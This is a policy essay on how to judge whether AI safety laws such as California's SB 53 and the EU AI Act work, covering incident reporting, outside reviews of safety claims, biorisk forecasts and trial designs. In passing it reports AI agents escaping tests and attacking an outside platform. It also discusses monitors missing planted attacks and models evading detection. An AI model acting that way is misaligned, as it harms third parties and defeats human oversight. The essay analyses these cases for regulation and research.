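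Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. A wider definition wouldn't have helped during those days, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. KQED also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that have publicly disclosed such escapes. Their rivals may have had none, may not have looked for them, or may have chosen not to disclose them.

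The EU AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission since August 2025. It covers more kinds of harm than SB 53, including serious damage to property or the environment and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. But an incident must have led to one of these harms, directly or indirectly, to count, so the Act, like SB 53, doesn't cover most close calls.

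The public doesn't know how many incidents developers have reported under either law. The Commission doesn't seem to have published a count. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes California's confidential portal, where developers and members of the public file reports. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the state must produce yearly summaries of the reports in anonymised and combined form. If the first summary contains no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether none occurred or whether they went undetected.

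The state recommendations that Newsom ordered came out in November, and Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says they would expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown. It also cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and exploited flaws on outside platforms. If the true number is around 24 a year, researchers could detect a halving with about two years of data before the change and two years after, provided that the definition of an incident and the effort to find incidents stayed the same.

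OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring for such incidents while companies train and test their models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as warning that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. He may be right, and he accepts that such safeguards may be needed anyway. The monitoring would matter more for measurement than the reporting duty would.

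### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the law isn't the reason these documents exist. The law did, however, make it illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework.

This could make companies' promises more reliable, but it could also lead them to promise less, as fear of lawsuits seems to have led New York employers to publish fewer audits. There are some signs that AI companies are promising less. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode accuses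 Anthropic of adding a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

None of this shows that SB 53 caused the retreat. Competition would also give companies a reason to drop a promise to pause. The law does require a large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, so outsiders can now see when a developer weakens a promise.

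The main public dispute over compliance remains unresolved. In February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. A year without a known penalty could result from full compliance or from a lack of enforcement.

After its Astra model reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI also paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. This is better evidence than a published promise because OpenAI delayed its own work for safety. But the pause came less than a month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the embarrassment might have led to the same decision without SB 53.

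To credit the law, a researcher would have to show that companies stopped or delayed dangerous work more often because their frameworks had become binding. Records of such decisions before 2026 would help. A comparison with developers below the $500 million threshold would help in principle, but only a few companies train frontier models.

AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", without verified compliance. Ziosi and colleagues, who studied the law for Carnegie, see its purpose as producing evidence that later policies can use. By that standard, the law can succeed before it prevents any harm, though it missed the attack on Hugging Face.

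### Outside reviews of a company's safety claims

A company can also argue that catastrophe is unlikely and let outsiders check the argument. Among other claims, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 rates it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment the company doesn't know about, meaning that the model consistently pursues harmful goals without anyone noticing. It rates safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a model exists.

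The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the first claim. Suppose "very unlikely" means 2 percent and the safeguards would fail 40 percent of the time. The chance of both is 0.8 percent. If the first number should have been 20 percent, the chance of both is 8 percent, and the company's estimate is too low by a factor of ten even if no catastrophe occurs.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave a best guess that the risk was low, but they based it mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

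For judging whether regulation works, the reason a risk is low matters more than the rating itself. SB 53 didn't limit what the models could do, so a risk that is low because of limited abilities is no evidence for the law, and it may rise as the models improve. It would be evidence for the law if a later review found that the risk was low because of safeguards Anthropic had added to meet a legal duty.

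The October review was fairly light. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the conclusions didn't change. METR had much more access for two November reviews about AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

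Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR works in a building that also hosts staff from AI companies, some of its employees have close friends at those companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever access it grants. These are fair objections to treating METR as a regulator, but weaker objections to its findings, which have often been unwelcome to Anthropic. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that part of an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic's power to withdraw access is a bigger worry, because it could in principle keep unfavorable results from becoming public, as happened in New York when employers with bad audits didn't post them.

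Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for such reviews. They place the best current practice at the first level and say that the top two aren't yet feasible. Only at the fourth could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They also warn that an auditor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems.

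Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse, and that it had not noticed the gap earlier. A reviewer who read the safety policy during those months would have read about a safeguard that wasn't fully working.

Reviews would be better evidence if someone tested the reviewers. A company could hide ten known faults in the material under review, such as a monitor it had switched off, and count how many the reviewers found. The more they found, the more weight a clean review would deserve. If they found only two, it would deserve little, however independent they were. The same reviewers could then compare companies before and after a law made outside review compulsory.

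### Forecasts with and without a safeguard

When there are no events to count, researchers can ask people how likely the events are. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The researchers asked how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that likelihood would change under various conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median expert's answers in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

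| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were company measures that stop users from getting around a model's refusals, plus a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. If the forecast is right, together they remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points, or at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year. Confirming that reduction by counting epidemics would take about 1,700 years of data from before the law and another 1,700 from after it.

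A forecast like this is useful for choosing between policies, but it is not a measurement. The experts assumed that the safeguards were in place, whereas a real law might be poorly enforced or miss foreign suppliers. The 0.4 percent covers both safeguards, so it doesn't show what the screening law would do by itself. The forecast also applies only if half of non-experts can make the virus, and if that never happens, nobody will be able to check whether the forecast was accurate.

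It is also hard to check whether people can tell a 0.3 percent risk from a 1 percent risk. If forecasters gave 300 separate events a 0.3 percent chance each and none happened, the true risk could still be 1 percent, by the rule of three. Forecasters therefore have to earn trust on related questions that resolve sooner.

Forecasters have a mixed record of predicting what AI can do. Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Active Site, a research group, ran a randomised trial with 153 people to test whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, and found that mid-2025 models made no significant difference to completing a core set of tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results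 more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology did, and that most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of an outbreak in 2028.

The forecasts also moved closer together after participants saw the trial and one another's answers. This agreement may reflect shared information, but people can also converge on the same mistake.

A forecast would count as evidence about a law only if researchers asked about the law as enacted, including how well companies would obey it. Researchers could also ask about an earlier outcome that can be checked within a year, such as the share of suspicious test orders that DNA suppliers would fill with and without a screening law. Inspectors could then place such orders to check the forecasts. Forecasters who were accurate would deserve more attention when they estimated the law's effect on epidemics.

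### Whether indirect evidence is enough

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether a reactor needs another backup pump without waiting for a large sample of meltdowns. If legislators accepted only counts of the harm itself as evidence, nobody could show that even a good law against rare disasters worked, or that repealing it was safe. On this view, near misses, inspections and forecasts are the normal evidence for such laws, and it would be unreasonable to treat them as inferior substitutes for a randomised trial.

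Critics can reply that a reactor's protections are pumps and valves with known failure rates, while the link between an AI company's safety measures and a catastrophe is mostly a matter of judgement. The companies also control most of the evidence and have a stake in what it shows. A law could improve companies' paperwork while the danger grew, much as in Burnat and Davidson's model of proxy compliance.

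The reply is convincing against any claim that a law has cut the risk of catastrophe by some percentage, but much less convincing against narrower claims. Suppose a law requires companies to monitor their AI agents, and independent testers plant simulated attacks before and after it takes effect. If monitors missed 40 percent of the attacks before the law and 10 percent after it, while monitors not covered by the law still missed 40 percent, the law has cut the safeguard's failure rate by three quarters. The risk of disasters that only this safeguard would stop has fallen by the same proportion, as long as real attacks resemble the planted ones.

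Nobody has published such a test for SB 53. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot run with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, suggests that one could cover several companies at once. It assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies would operate outside their developers' control. But METR carried out the pilot after SB 53 took effect, so it can serve as a baseline only for later laws, such as New York's, which takes effect in January 2027. Testers would still be unsure how closely planted attacks resembled real ones, because a capable model trying to avoid detection would look for attacks that they hadn't thought of.

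## How much proof to require, and how to write laws that can be tested

Legislators usually have to vote on an AI law before anyone can know whether it works. They can wait for better evidence, pass rules that will produce it, or act now and correct mistakes later. California faced this choice in 2024, when its legislature passed Senate Bill (SB) 1047. The bill, a forerunner of SB 53, would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm.

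### The case for waiting

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, opposed California's SB 1047. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. She also objected that the bill relied on safety tests and official guidance that didn't exist yet. Eight days later, eight California Democrats in Congress told the governor that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Industry and advocacy groups called the harms "entirely theoretical" in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024).

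Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but insisted that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. In a press release on the California State Senate website, he said that leading AI experts had helped write it and that nobody can enforce companies' voluntary promises.

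The bill's critics in Congress wanted to act on some harms without waiting for more evidence. Lofgren saw "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation. In another letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) supported the bill's whistleblower protections and public reporting, and argued that AI-assisted weapons should be stopped by controlling the physical tools for making them. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, consists largely of reporting duties and whistleblower protections.

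The economist John Cochrane defends a more general version of this position. In *AI Must We Act Now*, a Cato Institute podcast, he and Bourne discuss a statement by hundreds of economists and technologists who want governments to steer AI. Cochrane replies that anyone who wants to regulate should document a market failure, show how a rule could fix it, and consider how the rule itself could fail. He says aviation became safe without regulators telling Orville Wright how to set the flaps. He would deal with problems as they appear, and he fears that a licensing agency for AI models would become a censor.

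This approach avoids expensive laws that do nothing, but it leaves people unprotected while the evidence builds up. That may be tolerable if the harm grows slowly and a later law can stop it, but not if the first clear evidence is an epidemic. Since 2024, AI agents have escaped from tests and attacked outside companies, so some evidence of danger came before any catastrophe. A supporter of the veto can fairly say that the delay did little harm and led to a better law, but it could also have been a risky decision that happened to turn out well.

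A deeper problem with demanding a proven remedy is that nobody can show a law works until some government tries it. One state can reasonably wait for another's results, but if every state waits, there will be no results.

Opponents of SB 1047 also asked for less evidence of the harm that regulation does. Lofgren warned that developers might leave California or withhold their models. Her one example was Meta's decision not to release some models in Europe. Such predictions can be badly wrong. *Toward a Culture of Persistent Regulatory Experimentation and Evaluation* (Greenstone, 2009) describes the fight over catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust. In the 1970s, people claimed that the converters would cost as much as $300 per car, and carmakers said that fuel economy would fall by up to 20 percent. The converters cost about $165, and the first model required to have one had 13.5 percent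 better fuel economy than its predecessor.

AI laws can pass Cochrane's test more easily than he suggests, because a market failure can exist without a record of past disasters. Nudify apps harm third parties, and a developer whose model caused an epidemic would pay for only a tiny part of the damage. Economists would recognise both as market failures, but showing that a particular rule would fix them is much harder.

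### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high bar for evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, because the available evidence is not a fair sample of the harm. Companies choose what to disclose. When Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to detect than others. A model's insults against an ethnic group are much easier to notice than slightly less favorable descriptions of its members. And a dangerous system can have a good record until its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

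Casper and colleagues also compare the AI debate with earlier ones over tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". They quote both alongside Lofgren, who wrote that current evidence did not justify the precautions SB 1047 would impose on freely available models.

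Lofgren isn't wrong just because the arguments sound alike. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas in 2024 nobody had comparable evidence about AI and mass casualties. Casper and colleagues also picked cases in which the warnings were right, while Cochrane picks warnings he thinks were wrong, such as those about the "population bomb" and the exhaustion of natural resources. To find out how often waiting is a mistake, someone would have to list all the serious warnings about new technologies over several decades, without knowing the outcomes, and then check how many came true.

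The proposal in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* is more convincing than the comparison. The paper distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Ignorance about a risk may be a reason to postpone a ban, but the paper argues that it is a reason to introduce process rules now. It lists 15 measures, including a register of frontier models, outside risk assessments and incident reports.

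They argue that these measures have to be compulsory because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers warn that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later persuade a jury. If every developer had to document its risks, courts could compare one company's precautions with another's.

Casper and colleagues hold inaction to the same standard as action, since they count what society fails to learn as a downside of waiting. But they are less demanding about process rules, whose burdens they consider generally light. Local Law 144 is a process rule, yet fear of lawsuits apparently led some employers to hide their audits. An outside risk assessment also takes a larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. Casper and colleagues reply that the major developers have already promised to do much of this. If so, the rules would cost those developers little but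 would also reveal less new information.

Process rules also produce more evidence about dangers than about remedies. A hundred incident reports could convince a legislature that AI agents often escape from tests, but they wouldn't show whether mandatory monitoring prevents escapes unless some companies had to start monitoring before others.

### Acting first and revising later

Greenstone would treat regulations more like new drugs. The government would try a rule on a small scale where possible, and publicly funded independent researchers would evaluate it. A review board would then repeal the rule if its costs exceeded its benefits and expand it if it worked. If the board missed its deadline, the rule would lapse.

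Governments can also agree in advance how to respond to particular evidence. Suppose legislators disagree about whether AI can help a novice make a virus. They could pass a law now that would require DNA suppliers to screen every order if a specified trial shows that AI can provide such help. Sceptics could vote for the law because they expect the trial to find no such effect. In a 2024 article quoted by Casper and colleagues, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors ask for a "high evidentiary standard" only when a policy is "highly committal", which leaves room for cheaper steps that a government can reverse.

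Whether to pass a law before testing it depends on what happens if it fails. Suppose a law costs 100 a year and has a 40 percent chance of preventing harm worth 500 a year. The expected gain is 0.4 × 500 − 100, or 100 a year, so passing the law at the start of a five-year study is worth 500 more than waiting for the results. But there is a 60 percent chance that the law doesn't work. If the legislature would keep it even then, the expected loss after the study is 0.6 × 100, or 60 a year, which cancels the gain in a little more than eight years. If the law had less than a 20 percent chance of working, passing it first would bring an expected loss even during the study.

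Governments often fail to evaluate rules after adopting them. Morgenstern's *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* finds that many obstacles to rigorous evaluation remain despite a presidential order and support from experts and bipartisan groups. In *How to Design Rules for Ex-Post Evaluation*, Kay and Migueis (2025) cite a 2024 official review that found independent US financial regulators had evaluated few of their existing rules. They note that one likely reason is that officials may have more to lose from exposing a failure than to gain from publicising a success.

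The opposite mistake is to repeal a good law too soon, as a review board might have done with the car safety standards. The board would also struggle to judge laws meant to prevent catastrophes, because catastrophes are too rare for counting them to show whether the laws work.

Greenstone admits that the proposal doesn't directly address failures to regulate. The board would review every existing law, but nobody would have to review a decision not to pass one. A legislature could correct this by setting conditions for reconsidering a bill it rejects. If it votes down a bill on AI agents, for example, it could specify the number or kind of incidents that would trigger another vote.

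### The baseline and the outcome measure

All three positions depend on being able to tell whether a law worked, and legislators can make that much easier by how they write it. They can start by making sure that somebody records the harm before the law takes effect. The US Census Bureau changed its annual health insurance survey just as the Affordable Care Act came into effect, which made it much harder to separate the effect of the law from the effect of the new survey. Kay and Migueis recommend collecting data under both the old and new definitions for a while, which means extra work for companies or survey staff. Collecting a new baseline can also delay protection by a year or more, unless it begins while legislators are still debating the bill.

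The law should also name the measure it is supposed to change. Under the US Clean Air Act, Los Angeles has "non-attainment" status until its air quality improves, as Legal Planet's *Regulatory Field Experiments* (2012) explains. Pollution is still a surrogate for illness, but everyone knows which number has to fall. Officials may, however, neglect whatever the law doesn't name. The strictest rules also apply to the dirtiest places, so a simple comparison with cleaner cities would make the rules look harmful.

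The EU AI Act has review clauses but no such number. As adopted in 2024, it requires the European Commission to review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, and to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. These reports must pay particular attention to regulators' resources, fines, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market, none of which is a measure of harm. The Commission must consider effects on health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes amendments, but the Act sets no method for measuring them.

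Postponing the high-risk rules has also left little time before the first full report. By August 2029, the rules for stand-alone systems will have applied for 20 months and those for AI inside products for 12. The studies of earlier internet laws that measured harm took five years or more.

### Who gets the rule first

Governments often have practical reasons to phase in a rule, and doing so also gives researchers a control group. In 2002, US bond dealers had to start reporting their trades to a public system, beginning with large issues of safer bonds. Regulators added other bonds later, so researchers could compare bonds inside and outside the system. Such comparisons work best for effects that appear quickly, because the control group usually comes under the rule within a year or two. Companies in the later group may also comply early.

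A size threshold can create a control group that lasts longer. When Congress limited debit-card fees for large US banks but not for small ones, a study that Kay co-wrote compared the two groups. The large banks lost a lot of fee income but recovered more than 90 percent of it by charging depositors more, a side effect that a study of card fees alone would have missed. But some companies will stay small to avoid the rule. Several rules may also begin at the same threshold, which makes it hard to tell which one had the effect.

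Thresholds work even better when they use a score. In the early 1980s the US government scored 690 hazardous waste sites for danger and made the 400 highest-scoring sites, all above 28.5, eligible for a federal clean-up. A site with a score of 29 is probably much like one with 28, so Greenstone and a co-author compared house prices near sites just above and just below the line. A regulator could score AI products for risk the same way, as long as companies couldn't adjust their scores.

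Random assignment gives the clearest answer, and governments have used it for benefits as well as for inspections. In 2008 Oregon chose people by lottery from a waiting list for public health insurance. The main objection to random assignment is that it treats similar people or companies differently and may make those who most need protection wait. According to Legal Planet, lawyers who want cleaner air in the most polluted places probably wouldn't accept it. Greenstone replies that if there isn't enough money to cover everyone, a lottery is the fairest way to choose. A company that had to obey a rule a year before its rival might also sue. US courts usually uphold economic rules that have a plausible reason, but an agency would be less likely to lose if the statute explicitly required it to randomise.

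### Data, evaluators and expiry dates

Researchers can't use any of these designs if companies don't share the data. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study certain risks. But a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets, and the law covers a chatbot only if it counts as one of these services. Privacy is a bigger obstacle for chatbots than for most products, since the conversations most useful to researchers are often the most intimate.

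Evaluation also needs money and people who are willing to conclude that a law has failed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission assigns different analysts to draft a rule and to evaluate it, which requires more staff. Australia's online safety regulator, by contrast, is evaluating the restriction it enforces.

New York City's Local Law 25 of 2026 is a weaker example. It orders the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, so the study won't show whether Local Law 144 has helped applicants to private companies. Local Law 25 doesn't require a baseline, a control group or any particular outcome measure, and it provides no money. The department must report within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for finishing it and expires only when the department submits the report.

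An expiry date for the regulation itself would put more pressure on legislators to look at the evidence, but it can come before there is enough evidence to judge the regulation. The US ban on certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" lapsed in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it. The ban had left existing guns and large magazines legal, and researchers studying it for the Justice Department said that year that it was still too early to assess definitively its effect on gun crime. An expiry date also gives companies a reason to wait instead of investing in compliance, and to lobby against renewal.

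The EU AI Act has no general expiry date, so its rules will stay in force even if the Commission's report is highly critical. A compromise is to let the expensive duties expire but keep the duty to report data, so that researchers can see what happens to the harm afterwards.

Some governments have also kept temporary changes that seemed to work. *Smarter regulation through experiments* forecasts that rule changes New South Wales made during the pandemic and then kept will bring net benefits of 3.1 billion Australian dollars over ten years. That forecast still needs to be checked against actual results.

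### A plan for a chatbot-safety law

Suppose a state wants to reduce self-harm among people who confide in chatbots. The chatbots already show a crisis line's phone number when a user talks about suicide. A new law would require them to offer an immediate connection to a human counsellor. The rates and user numbers below are invented.

The statute names one main outcome measure, the share of at-risk users treated in hospital for a self-inflicted injury within 90 days. Suicides would be too rare to compare. The measure leaves out other psychiatric visits because a good counsellor may send more people to hospital before they hurt themselves. Hospital records also include people who switch to a chatbot that the law doesn't cover.

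A year before the law takes effect, chatbots begin asking adult users for permission to link their records, long before any crisis. A state statistics office links the records, so companies never see medical records and researchers never see names. In this baseline year, 4 percent of at-risk users have such an injury. Researchers need this figure to plan the trial and to notice if companies improve their safeguards for everyone before it begins.

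The crisis line can't hire enough counsellors to serve everyone in the first year, so a lottery decides which half of the at-risk users are offered a connection. The others still see the phone number. An independent board can stop the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse.

**Size.** The trial needs about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 4 to 3 percent. If 4 million adults in the state use these chatbots, 3 percent of them show signs of risk during the year, and a tenth of those have given permission, the trial will have 12,000 participants, which is enough.

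**Decision.** The statute also sets out in advance what each result will lead to.

| Injury rate with the connection, compared with the other group | Verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lower by at least 0.7 points | Success | Everyone gets the connection, and the duty becomes permanent |
| Lower by 0.3 to 0.7 points | Unclear | The trial continues for another year |
| Lower by less than 0.3 points, or slightly higher | Failure | The duty expires in six months unless the legislature renews it |
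| Higher by at least 0.7 points | Harm | The duty ends at once |

These limits follow from the trial's margin of error, which is about 0.7 points. An estimated fall of less than 0.3 points rules out the 1-point fall that the law was meant to achieve. If the connection had no effect, the trial would have about an 80 percent chance of ending in one of the last two rows. Legislators who would accept a half-point fall would need about 22,700 people in each group.

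The trial's results may not apply to everyone, because people who agree to share their medical records may differ from those who refuse. Minors would need a parent's permission, so the plan starts with adults, although many chatbot laws aim to protect children. The new calls could also keep other callers waiting. Both groups in the trial use the same crisis line, so comparing them wouldn't reveal this delay, and the state should track waiting times separately.

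The trial also tests the safeguard only where companies provide it, so inspectors would need to check whether they do. They would hold scripted conversations with every covered chatbot, before and after the law starts, and count how often it offers a connection when it should. If fewer than, say, 80 percent of these conversations led to an offer after a year, enforcement would have failed even if the trial had succeeded. The legislature should then spend more on inspectors or raise the fines instead of repealing the duty.
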